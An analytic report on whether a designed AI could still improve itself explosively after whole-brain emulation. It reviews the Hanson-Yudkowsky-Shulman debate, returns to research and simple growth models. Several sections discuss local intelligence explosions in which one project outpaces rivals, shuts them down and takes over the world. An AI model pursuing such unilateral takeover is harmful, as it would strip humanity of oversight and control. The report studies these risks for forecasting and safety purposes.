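# Whether a hand-coded AI intelligence explosion remains possible after whole-brain emulation

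## What is being asked, and where the question came from

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which software would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built it, but economists and AI theorists have written about it at length because a person in software could do any job that needs only a screen, and an employer could run as many of them, and as fast, as the available computers allow. AI research is one of those jobs. This report asks whether a designed AI could still improve itself so quickly that it surpasses everyone else, including the emulations ("ems"), if emulations arrive before anyone has designed a human-level AI.

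Carl Shulman raised the question in November 2008, as a guest in a blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments.

### How to copy a brain, and what the copies could do

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the standard version of the plan, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. With present methods, the detailed scan requires a dead brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices that are often just tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons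 from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes to produce a wiring diagram. To turn the diagram into a running model, modellers add equations for how each neuron responds to incoming signals and how connections strengthen or weaken, and they fit the unknown values to recordings from living brains.

Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that a complete list of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate a brain, even if nobody understood the whole or could say why a given patch of cortex has the layout it has. A team might therefore have a working mind and still have no idea how to design one.

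An emulation also differs from an imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would contain the memory trace itself or report that there was none. This report therefore counts a language model as designed AI, however much human writing it was trained on.

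Because an emulated person is software, a project can copy her, or save her state and restore it later. A project that scans one good engineer, the template, can then run a thousand copies of her, or a million with enough hardware. Shulman pointed out that a project could run an emulation at high speed while it learned a new field and then duplicate it, so that every copy started out knowing the field. If plenty of computing power already exists when the first affordable emulation appears (a hardware overhang), going from one such worker to millions need not take long. Shulman also imagined a project that regularly restored its workers from earlier saved states and checked how each modification affected their motives before keeping it.

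An emulation may run faster than a human brain, so the time it experiences (subjective time) can differ from time in the outside world (clock time). In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson guessed that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. One calendar day would then be about two years and nine months for the emulation. He also said the era of emulations might last only a year or two of clock time before something else followed, though he did not know what. For the emulations, that would be one or two thousand years, a long time in which to invent something.

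### Designed AI, and how "hand-coded" came to cover trained networks

Hand-coded AI is AI that people design rather than copy from a particular brain. The phrase literally means a program that someone writes line by line, but hardly any important AI system is now made that way. Engineers write a neural network's architecture and training procedure, and training produces the numbers the network uses to compute its outputs.

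The older phrase can cover both kinds of system because of what they have in common. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, listed direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution as separate routes to human-level AI. He doubted that direct programming would be the one to succeed, but he thought all three were likely to be "extendible", meaning that whoever reached human level by one of them could probably improve the program, the learning algorithm or the evolutionary search, and so get something better than human. Emulation is not obviously extendible in this way, because past a certain point, a more faithful copy of an engineer is no more capable than the engineer.

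Some cases fall between emulation and designed AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that builders might use only a few key insights about brains, and that the result might be very unlike a human. This approach, called neuromorphic AI, borrows the brain's working principles without copying any one brain, and it counts as designed AI. An emulation that its owners have edited heavily is harder to classify. An emulated engineer with slightly improved abilities is still an emulation, but after enough editing the word no longer fits, and nobody has proposed a precise point at which that happens.

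### The intelligence explosion, local and broad

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, because a system improves its own ability to make improvements and each gain helps produce the next.

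The outcome is not certain, though Good called it unquestionable. Chalmers identified the weak point as the assumption that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis. It might fail because of diminishing returns. He imagined a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, these gains level off at a total of about 21%, so there would be recursive self-improvement without an explosion.

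A world can also speed up without an explosion in Good's sense. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated this with Hanson's model of an economy in which computers running emulations replace skilled workers. Hanson had concluded that this economy would double in size on the order of every few months, yet nobody in the model is smarter than the smartest human. Chalmers made a related distinction between a speed explosion, in which minds get faster, and an intelligence explosion, in which they get better. Emulation provides a fairly direct route to a speed explosion, but much of the dispute is about whether it would also lead to an intelligence explosion.

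An intelligence explosion could be local, happening inside one project that comes to outweigh the rest of the world, or broad, shared across many projects. Yudkowsky sketched both extremes. In the local extreme, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is of no use to another. A seven-day lead over a rival becomes a very large one, and the leader can shut the rival down. The result is a singleton, a single decision-maker with effective control of the world. In the broad extreme, AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements, selling a discovery pays better than keeping it secret, and projects that fall behind can easily catch up. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local picture, mainly because he expected very large returns from using intelligence to increase intelligence.

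### "Emulations Go Foom"

"Foom" was the debate's slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. On 22 November 2008 Hanson published a post called "Emulations Go Foom", which worked through the AI scenario he said he understood best. He looked for a point at which one project might take over the world and did not find one.

In Hanson's scenario, an emulation that costs more to run than a human of the same speed earns has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that undercuts most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Investors therefore back dozens of groups once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most of the groups fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain,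 so he thought competitors could copy the winning approach, and he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

The leading teams then compete to cut costs by simplifying the model, checking each time that the emulated person stays sane. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to be easy and further savings to be hard, coming mostly from many small improvements. When the cost falls well below the wages of some profession, someone starts selling emulations. Regulators and customers take months or years to accept them. Different teams may be the first to emulate a brain, the first to sell emulations, and the first to make them very cheap. The winners become enormously rich, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson saw no way for this to lead to a takeover without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

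After that, emulations and their owners dominate the economy. Fast emulations work on better chips and better emulations, and some groups try "larger reorganizations" of the minds themselves. Growth settles at a faster rate, as Hanson believed it had after the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He expected a vast range of new ways to expand and rearrange minds, but thought people would find the easy ones first. Based on his AI experience (nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA), he expected the remaining problems to be very hard, though a society that wealthy might be able to solve them.

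Shulman responded to that remark in the comments, asking, "When does hand-coded AI come into the picture here?" He asked Hanson to suppose that an emulation could spend a hundred years studying the relevant work in eight hours of clock time, and then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than a human. Did Hanson really conclude from his experience that these copies could not build a superhuman AI, hand-coded at least to begin with, in a month? Shulman's figures come to some 83 million years of work in that month. He offered them as a challenge and did not derive them.

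Yudkowsky also doubted that a project could make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper without understanding the software well enough to write an AI from scratch. He thought that anyone who could make them that much cheaper could also upgrade them. Hanson answered that the savings were relative to a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary. His answer is reasonable for the early savings, but it is less informative about what people would know by the end of the process.

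Hanson replied to the commenters as a group that his scenario assumed whole-brain emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence", and that other scenarios would need other posts. This is a fair way to keep a thought experiment manageable, but it doesn't answer Shulman's question. Hanson excluded designed AI by assumption, and the only reason he gave for expecting it not to arrive for a long time was that the problems had looked hard to him.

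### Three questions in one

To ask whether an explosion "remains possible" is to ask at least three things, and a person can consistently answer them differently.

Could designed AI be much more capable than emulations? If human brains are near the limit of what is achievable, or at a local peak from which better designs are hard to reach, designed AI might match emulations or be cheaper, but it would not far surpass them. Chalmers thought both ideas were not very plausible on their face, but worth mentioning.

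Whether the climb would be fast depends on the returns to research, meaning how much efficiency rises as research effort accumulates. It also depends on whose time we count. A climb that takes one calendar month would be abrupt for humans trying to react, but rival emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have about 83 subjective years to notice it and respond.

The speed of an intelligence explosion doesn't determine whether one project could produce it alone. Even if AI improved very quickly, many projects might advance together if discoveries leaked or everyone bought them. One project might also win a fairly slow race by keeping its discoveries secret and maintaining its lead.

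On this reading, Hanson already accepts in his 2008 post that there is room for further improvement after emulation. He doubts that the later, harder steps would come quickly, and he comes close to ruling out a takeover by a single project. Shulman challenges him on speed in the comments, and elsewhere in the debate he also disputes the point about single projects. Much of the apparent disagreement between them comes from treating these separate questions as one.

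### Why ask it now

As of late 2026, designed AI, in the form of large trained networks, is well ahead of emulation, the reverse of the order the question assumes. Nobody has emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one. In autumn 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues judged emulation work on both species to be at the proof-of-concept stage and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on the goal. Emulation had been a minority choice for some time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole-brain emulation was picked by 46% of the respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence, and by none of those from among the hundred most cited AI authors. In 2008 the case for taking emulation seriously was that it had a well-defined goal,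 whereas Sandberg and Bostrom saw no clear way to measure how far AI was from success.

So the question now assumes that emulation arrives before human-level designed AI, which would probably happen only if designed AI stalled short of human level or governments held it there for a long time. The question is still useful because an emulation is about the clearest case of research labour that runs on computers, since it can do roughly what the person whose brain was scanned could do. Arguments about what happens when such labour becomes cheap and plentiful also apply, with corrections, to AI systems that do AI research, whose abilities are much more uneven.

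The conditional also bears on the debate over whether to favour emulation because minds built like ours might be easier to align with human values. Bostrom uses the term "second transition" for the later arrival of designed AI in a world that emulations have already changed. If that transition would follow within a year or two of clock time and still lead to an intelligence explosion, then developing emulation first would provide a short delay, plus whatever the emulations could accomplish in that time at their own speed.

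## Arguments from scenarios: would emulated researchers build self-improving AI?

If human researchers can design an AI, emulated researchers can design one faster. From this Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, concluded that a world of emulations is not a stable resting point. Research continues until someone builds a designed AI, or else it stops for good. Spelled out, and extended to an intelligence explosion, the argument runs roughly like this:

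1. An emulated researcher can do whatever research the scanned person could have done, and an employer can run her at high speed and in many copies.
2. Given enough work, human researchers could design an AI that is better than people at AI research.
3. Extra research labour brings that AI forward by enough that it arrives soon in clock time.
4. Somebody puts emulations to work on the problem, and nobody stops them permanently.
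5. Once the AI exists, it improves itself faster than people or emulations can keep up with.

Salamon's conclusion doesn't specify dates, so it could be true even if the AI took a thousand years to arrive and then improved slowly. That isn't enough to support Shulman's 2008 challenge to Hanson, which was about dates.

### A million copies, and the computers to run them

Nobody in the debate disputes that an emulated AI researcher could do AI research, but people can reasonably disagree about how many of these researchers an employer could run and at what speed.

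Shulman's hundred years of study in eight hours would require an emulation to run at about 110,000 times human speed. His month of work would require a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. By that rule, the eight hours of study would use about as much hardware as 110,000 emulations at human speed, and the month of work would use about as much as a billion.

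Shulman's guest post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* suggests how large a project's workforce might be. He argued that as soon as emulations cost less than skilled staff, a government could run "many millions" of them at human speed on the nation's server farms. Their first improvements would bring the workforce to the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions. A billion is a few to a hundred times more than that, so the figures in his challenge fit a project that is already some way into its improvements.

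A century of study may also make an emulated researcher less flexible. Hanson expects minds to become set in their ways with experience, so that emulations can no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. A researcher who has already studied for a century would have less time left to change her mind about how AI works.

A more serious difficulty is that the faster researchers think, the longer they seem to wait for their computers. Salamon pointed out that emulations would speed up along with computers, so to them computers would not seem to improve. This matters little for programs written by hand, which require mostly thought and short tests. But if training a network takes a calendar month, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience an 83-year wait for the result. Training runs would also use computers that could otherwise run researchers.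 Shulman's month therefore looks harder to achieve for trained networks than for the hand-written programs his phrase suggests, although researchers with decades to think between runs would presumably waste fewer of them.

### Could people design it at all?

Hanson accepts that people could eventually design human-level AI. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he answers readers who thought such AI would follow emulation within hours. He estimates that at past rates of progress, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and longer in most.

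Shulman's challenge is harder to answer than that estimate suggests. If a million copies of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann would not be enough, he asked, what about a billion, a trillion, or a trillion trillion? Anyone who believes that some finite amount of human research would produce the AI has to agree that some amount of emulated research would too. They can still disagree about how much it would take and how soon anyone could afford it.

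The estimate of centuries now looks much too long. A reader commented under Hanson's post that it has aged badly, which is hard to dispute now that designed AI is far ahead of emulation. But emulated researchers would not necessarily have an easy job, depending on why emulation came first. If governments had held designed AI back, the research might be nearly finished and need only permission to proceed. If the field had got stuck, thousands of capable people would already have failed at the problem, and it would be harder than today's progress suggests.

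Unlike those people, the emulations would have working brains to experiment on, which Shulman's challenge included "to precisely understand the workings of human minds and inform the hand-coding". Hanson doubts that this would even double the relative rate of progress in AI. He compares it to learning to program by inspecting other people's tangled machine code without the programmers' explanations. The comparison seems to leave out the most useful part, which is that a researcher could experiment on an emulation as well as inspect it. She could record every signal, alter one connection, and replay the same moment to see what changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. Both sides are guessing about whether this would raise AI's relative rate of progress by a factor of two or fifty.

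### From more researchers to more progress

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman expects fast progress because, in his scenario, a few thousand human staff, many of them not especially good, were enough to make emulation work. Millions of copies of the best engineers should therefore multiply the rate of progress, even if each additional researcher contributes less than the last. This is persuasive for emulation software, where the smaller group has already succeeded, but it does not automatically apply to designed AI, which nobody in the scenario has worked out how to build.

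In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson replies to an exaggerated version of the argument, in which a million emulated researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average and running a million times as fast, replace a thousand average humans. Progress would then be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. Hanson objects that those emulations would cost as much as a trillion running at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. He adds that a copy of a researcher who was brilliant in one field would not necessarily be brilliant after starting over in another, and that most innovation happens outside formal research. He also says that, where economists have measured it, progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers than in direct proportion to it.

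The square-root rule supports Hanson's case less than one might expect. With the hundred-billion-fold increase, progress would still be about 316,000 times faster, and three centuries of work would take a little over eight hours. The billion human-speed equivalents in Shulman's challenge are a million times Hanson's thousand researchers, so progress would be a thousand times faster and three centuries of work would take about sixteen weeks. Nobody has measured returns over such a large range, and the rule may break down long before that. But if it holds, Hanson's conclusion depends mainly on his doubts about whether anyone could assemble such a workforce early on and how much a field can advance through research alone.

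Hanson's own estimate measures AI progress in doublings of the whole economy, since he expects AI research to speed up about as much as everything else. At one doubling every fifteen years, three centuries of progress correspond to twenty doublings. If emulations arrive when AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an emulation economy that doubles every month. If half of that economy's growth comes from making more emulations and only half from innovation, the remaining AI progress would take twenty doublings.

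Hanson presents this as "a long age of em", because each doubling is long enough for an emulation to have a career of a century or more. That is a good answer to readers who doubt that emulation society is worth studying, but it concedes a great deal to Shulman. A government trying to prepare for designed AI would find both the month Shulman suggested and the ten to twenty months implied by Hanson's figures very short.

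### A halt that lasts

Salamon's alternative to designed AI was "somehow the stable cessation of research". The "somehow" is fair, because an ordinary competitive world, with or without emulations, is not among the four states she listed as stable once reached: totalitarianism, extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one.

A lasting halt would require everyone with enough hardware to hold back, or someone able to force them to. Hanson thinks that even restricting the copying of emulations would take strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage. A ban on AI research seems no easier to enforce, since the work consists of thinking and running programs. A ban would also be harder to keep among fast emulations, because ten calendar years would be ten thousand years of subjective time for those running at a thousand times human speed.

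On the other hand, emulations would give enforcers tools that no government has had. Salamon mentioned that a Big Brother could restore minds from a saved state to keep their goals from changing. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* examines pressures that favour groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group might enforce a ban reliably, but it would also be well suited to running a large secret AI project. Emulations might want a ban themselves, since designed AI would threaten their jobs. A halt is therefore conceivable, but someone would have to create and maintain it, and research would resume as soon as one capable group was free to do it.

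### Would it feed on itself?

Yudkowsky first responded to Hanson's scenario by saying that emulations are not recursive. In comments that he and Hanson reprinted, he called them "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and described the scenario as more of the same at a higher speed. An emulated engineer who designs a better chip can run faster on it, but she designs the next chip with the same mind. If nothing else changes, an intelligence explosion in Good's sense still requires a designed AI.

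Shulman nevertheless found a feedback loop in the emulation project. Its engineers work on emulation software, and each gain in efficiency lets the same computers run more engineers, who make the next gain. He wrote an equation for how fast research accumulates in such a project, but left open how efficiency rises with that research, which determines whether the loop speeds up or dies out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* applies the same reasoning to AI systems that automate AI research, which could become much more capable through better software on existing hardware. So Yudkowsky was right about the single emulated mind, but a project that employs millions of them can improve itself recursively even if none of them gets smarter.

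Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed over whether anyone who could cut the computing power an emulation needs a thousandfold would understand emulations well enough to upgrade them. Both can be right, because modellers can save computing power in different ways. If the first emulation tracks a great deal of chemistry inside each neuron, the modellers may find that they can leave most of it out. They could achieve a thousandfold saving this way without being able to upgrade the emulations, because they would have learned which physical details matter but hardly anything about how a brain solves a problem. If they instead replace a whole circuit with a short program that gives the same outputs, they know what the circuit computes, and can improve the program or use it in something that isn't a brain.

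Hanson expected the easy savings to run out, which would give competing projects a strong reason to move from leaving out detail to replacing circuits. Work on cheaper emulations would then start to turn into work on neuromorphic AI. *The Age of Em* avoids this by assuming that brains remain poorly understood. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption about a world full of people whose living costs depend on understanding brains.

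### Hanson's fifteen reasons

Hanson's fullest case against a runaway AI is a passage that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the local explosion it describes, a small team with one AI system, and resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in the system's architecture. Related innovations quickly follow, until the team is better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or at stealing. It takes over the world within days to months. Hanson says this looks suspiciously like "a super-villain comic book plot" and gives fifteen reasons to think it unlikely, which fall into six groups.

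| Hanson's numbering | Claim | What it counts against | Does recent AI progress bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | In 60 years of AI research, high-level architecture mattered only modestly, and new proposals are increasingly rare | One project winning through a secret design | Yes |
| 3 | Progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware | One project winning, unless it owns much of the hardware | Yes |
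| 4, 8, 10 | Minds are masses of capable detail: many modules contribute to each task, and humans are bad at most tasks their ancestors never faced | AI arriving soon | Yes, strongly |
| 5, 6, 7 | Human and other primate brains differ only modestly, and humans got ahead mainly by sharing culture | One project winning through a small change in design | Hardly |
| 9, 11 | Many human biases are useful, and very smart AI would still have many | One project winning because its AI reasons so much better | Yes, on 11 |
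| 12, 13, 14, 15 | Research is not vastly underfunded, most economic progress does not come from basic research or most research progress from a few geniuses, and intelligence helps research not vastly more than other tasks | AI arriving soon after emulation, and one project winning | Indirectly |

None of the fifteen claims implies that designed AI can't be built. The claims about detail come closest, since a mind with thousands of separately useful parts would take a long time to write.

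Before giving his reasons, Hanson lists what believers in a local explosion appeal to: the range of tasks humans can do, their victory over other primates, the common factor behind IQ scores, human biases, the supposed underfunding of research, and the supposed importance of genius. Reasons 5 to 15 mostly answer these points. If all the answers succeed, believers lose their supporting arguments, but Hanson still depends largely on the first four reasons for evidence against the explosion.

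Hanson also gives each reason on the list just a clause, and cites sources for only a few. A commenter on Muehlhauser's page complained that the assertions were much stronger than the cited sources justified, and Muehlhauser agreed.

AI progress since then has partly supported and partly weakened the first four reasons. In *AI Architecture*, Hanson grants that architecture has plausibly contributed substantially to performance, though probably less than hardware has. He notes that developers repeatedly start over with new architectures, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the choice unimportant. His view that minds consist mostly of detail has held up better than the delay he inferred from it. Large trained networks contain an enormous amount of detail, but training extracted it from data, so nobody had to write it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* lends some support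 to the claim that smart AI would keep many biases, arguing that AI trained on human thought reproduces human biases.

In a comment on Muehlhauser's page, J Storrs Hall, who had written a book on AI, separated two conclusions that Hanson had combined. In his view, Hanson was probably right that there would be no local explosion but wrong that AI was unlikely in the coming century. Hall expected something like the growth of aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. He thought that once people saw that AI worked, money and talent would pour in and speed up progress, which would attract more money. This feedback loop would span a whole industry, and most of the fifteen reasons do not count against it.

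They also don't apply to much of Shulman's scenario, because his project has a large part of a nation's computers and a staff of millions. Whether a lone genius can outdo the world is irrelevant to a project that can run more capable researchers than the world has ever had. The more relevant worries are whether its discoveries leak and whether rivals have staffs of their own.

### Emulations that improve themselves

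The five premises pass over a possible shortcut. Emulated researchers might leave AI design alone and work on one another.

Salamon admitted that a brain is probably not built for this. But if evolution can try variations, she said, so can we. A project could vary the biology of its emulations, or their education, and copy any version that does better across all its hardware. As with animal breeding, this can work without anyone knowing why. Speed would help too. At a thousand times human speed, a test of someone's research ability that lasts a year takes less than nine hours, and a twenty-year upbringing takes about a week. (The upbringing would require a model of how a brain grows, though, and a scan of an adult does not provide one.)

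Hanson expects much less from modifying emulated minds. In *The Age of Em*, emulations benefit from a limited set of tweaks, such as enlarging or shrinking brain regions or reducing the inclination for art, sex or parenting. In his scenario, nobody can usefully reorganise a mind beyond that, because brains are complex and poorly understood.

Emulation is attractive because it doesn't require understanding how the brain works, but without that understanding, an emulation is hard to modify. As Hanson explained in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a programmer can make a new computer behave like an old one, and then run an old program on it, without knowing how the program works. Changing the program is harder. Software engineers try to keep the parts of a program separate so that they can replace one without disturbing the rest, and they document what each part does.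 The brain has no such documentation, and nothing in evolution required its functions to be separate, which is why both Salamon and Hanson compare it to spaghetti code. A change that improves an emulated person's memory might also affect her judgment, and the project might not notice for months of her subjective time.

A critic on a mailing list disputed this comparison, arguing that the brain is highly modular and that an emulation with access to the state of every cell could keep its important memories and clear out the rest. Hanson answered in *Critical take on The Age of Em* that the evidence offered did not show the brain to be more modular than most software, and that it sounded like wishful thinking to call the brain a different type of software that is vastly easier to modify.

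Designed AI is probably still easier to improve than a scanned brain, because its engineers have the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and can change them and train again. A brain scan provides only the finished product. This advantage has little to do with clean code, which designed AI was supposed to have. Trained networks are tangled too, and engineers do not normally improve one by adjusting its numbers by hand.

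Self-improving emulations could either make designed AI unnecessary or lead to it, depending on how much they improve. If blind selection works very well, minds far beyond any human could exist before anyone designs an AI, and they could start an intelligence explosion. Salamon warned that edited brains can become inhuman fast, so it might be hard to say whether such minds were still emulations. If tweaks bring only modest gains, as Hanson expects, emulations would become somewhat better AI researchers and designed AI would arrive sooner.

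In the middle case, which seems the most natural, experiments that show which changes help will often also show what the changed circuits do, and this knowledge is as useful for building an AI as for improving a brain. On balance, improving emulated brains looks more likely to lead to designed AI than to replace it. That judgment assumes that selection without understanding reaches diminishing returns fairly early, which nobody can test without an emulated brain.

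### How far scenarios can settle it

A coherent path from emulation to designed AI is enough to support the claim that an explosion "remains possible", and Shulman provides one. Hanson's objections imply that several steps on it would be slower or more expensive, but not that any is impossible. A scenario's estimates of how likely the path is and how long it would take are only as reliable as its inputs.

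In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% after allowing for the chance that they don't. Even these estimates may be too high. In *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander checked a forecast that Hanson had praised, written in 1900 by the engineer John Watkins about life a century later. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. When Watkins was right, he had generally predicted that people would have a technology slightly beyond what existed. He wrongly expected efficiency to remove the letters C, X and Q from English, and Alexander saw the same kind of reasoning in Hanson's habit of assuming that competition will push the future towards the best institutions.

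The argument for designed AI after emulation depends on far fewer details than Hanson's picture of emulation society, so it has fewer ways to go wrong. But it does depend on quantities, and small changes in them matter. Hanson's ten-month figure assumes that AI is halfway to human level when emulations arrive. If AI were nine-tenths of the way on the same scale, the rest would take two doublings of the economy, or two months. If it had been stuck at that point for thirty years, nobody could say how long the last tenth would take.

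## Mathematical models of research that speeds itself up

How soon designed AI would follow emulation depends on how much each piece of research speeds up the next. Shulman's 2008 post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, contains a small model of this for a project whose emulated engineers work on emulation software. The stock of research, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulations so far. The hardware, h, is the computing power available to the project. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has h·e researchers at work, and each of them adds one researcher-year to the stock every year:

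ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman didn't specify the function e(s). Economists often use a power law, e = c·s^λ, where c is a constant and λ is the returns to research. Doubling efficiency requires doubling the stock if λ is 1, and quadrupling it if λ is 0.5. The power law is simple, and economists have estimated its exponent for other technologies, but no theory of emulation software implies it.

### Three kinds of growth

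Let s₀ be the stock at the start, and let T be the time the first workforce would need to double that stock if it stayed the same size. For any λ other than 1, the solution is

s = s₀ · [1 + (1 − λ)·t/T]^(1/(1 − λ))

When λ is below 1, the stock keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. At λ = 0.5, for example, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. This slowdown is milder than the one in Chalmers's example, where gains level off, because in Shulman's model the researchers keep working and efficiency has no upper limit.

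When λ is exactly 1, the solution is s = s₀·exp(t/T), which is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.7 T.

When λ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the stock becomes infinite at the finite time T/(λ − 1). A real stock can't become infinite, so the power law has to fail before then. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who studied the same kind of feedback in AI research, accept this in a footnote to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, noting that signals can travel only so fast through a given stock of hardware. A finite-time blow-up therefore means that growth accelerates until it meets some limit the equation leaves out.

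The exponent determines the shape of the curve, and T determines how quickly it unfolds. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show why both matter. In 1942, each neutron in that reactor produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that arrive late. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same multiplication factor.

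### What ten times the hardware does

Shulman wrote that steady doubling would require a very specific function e(s), and a different one for each amount of hardware h. With much less hardware, self-improvement would "slow to a crawl", and with ten times more, it would explode immediately.

His equation doesn't support this. If we measure time in units of hardware used, τ = h·t, the equation becomes ds/dτ = e(s), and h disappears. A project with ten times the hardware therefore goes through the same sequence of improvements in a tenth of the time. This holds for any function e(s), not only power laws. If efficiency would eventually level off, more hardware makes it level off sooner, but at the same point. Steady doubling requires e to be proportional to s, and it then happens at every h, with a doubling time that depends on h. Shulman's remark that each h needs a different function is correct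 only if the doubling time is fixed in advance.

His claim makes more sense as one about clock time. Governments and rivals would have time to respond to a course of improvement that took ten years, but might not if it took one. Hardware can also change the shape of the curve if the equation is extended. If human staff contribute research at a constant rate, more hardware brings forward the date when emulated labour overtakes theirs. If the project spends its earnings on more hardware, h rises along with e. Shulman held h fixed in the short run, and under that assumption the explosion has to come from λ.

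### A million emulated researchers

Suppose 5,000 people worked for two years to make emulation affordable, so the stock of research is 10,000 researcher-years. The project then gets hardware for a million emulated researchers at human speed, fewer than Shulman thought a government could run. This first emulated workforce would double the stock in a hundredth of a year, or just under four days.

With λ = 0.5, efficiency after t years is 1 + 50t times its starting value. After one year it has risen 51-fold, so hardware that ran one million researchers can run 51 million. After two years it has risen 101-fold, so it only about doubles in the second year.

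This calculation makes the very generous assumption that a million researchers do a million times the work of one. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other's results. By the square-root rule that Hanson cited, one million researchers do about 14 times the work of 5,000, instead of 200 times. The rule also applies to researchers the project adds later. The table shows the factor by which efficiency rises in the first year under each assumption. The stock is measured in researcher-years at the productivity of the original 5,000 researchers.

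| Returns to research, λ | Every researcher counts in full | Output grows with the square root of headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | about 3,000 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | about 2.4 billion | 13 |
| 1 | about 10^43 | 21 |
| 1.2 | infinite after 18 days | 56 |

Most of the values in the middle column are impossible, since nobody could make an emulation billions of times more efficient. Yet such values appear even at λ = 0.9, where growth is slowing down. In the right-hand column, even λ = 1.2 gives a rise that engineers might conceivably achieve, and efficiency doesn't blow up unless λ exceeds 2. Over the first year, duplication therefore matters more than whether λ is just above or just below 1.

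However, modelers can easily count duplication twice. Economists often estimate returns by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast its research workforce grew. Those researchers also duplicated each other's work, so the estimate already includes the loss. If λ = 0.5 came from such a comparison and the square-root rule holds, the returns before duplication must be 1, and efficiency rises 21-fold in the first year instead of 3.4-fold.

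The starting stock is just as important. Ten thousand researcher-years covers the project's own work, but the project also builds on decades of neuroscience and computer science. If the relevant stock is a million researcher-years, the same million emulations with λ = 0.5 raise efficiency by only 50% in the first year, even if every one counts in full. Shulman's case for rapid progress relies on the smaller figure, because he compares the emulated workforce with the few thousand people who finished the project. That comparison is reasonable if the remaining improvements are similar to the ones those people made, but the larger figure is more appropriate if they require new science.

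### Cheaper emulations or designed AI?

Shulman's equation covers one line of research, but his challenge to Hanson was about designed AI, which would compete with emulation software for the same researchers and machines. Suppose designed AI still needs N researcher-years, and the project wants to finish it as early as possible. The project can start on the AI immediately, or first make its emulated researchers cheaper to run so that more of them can work on the AI.

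The project should switch from improving emulation software to working on the AI when the emulation stock, s, reaches λN. An extra researcher-year spent on emulation software raises efficiency by a fraction λ/s, which saves the equivalent of λN/s researcher-years on the AI. Until s reaches λN, this saves more than the one researcher-year it uses.

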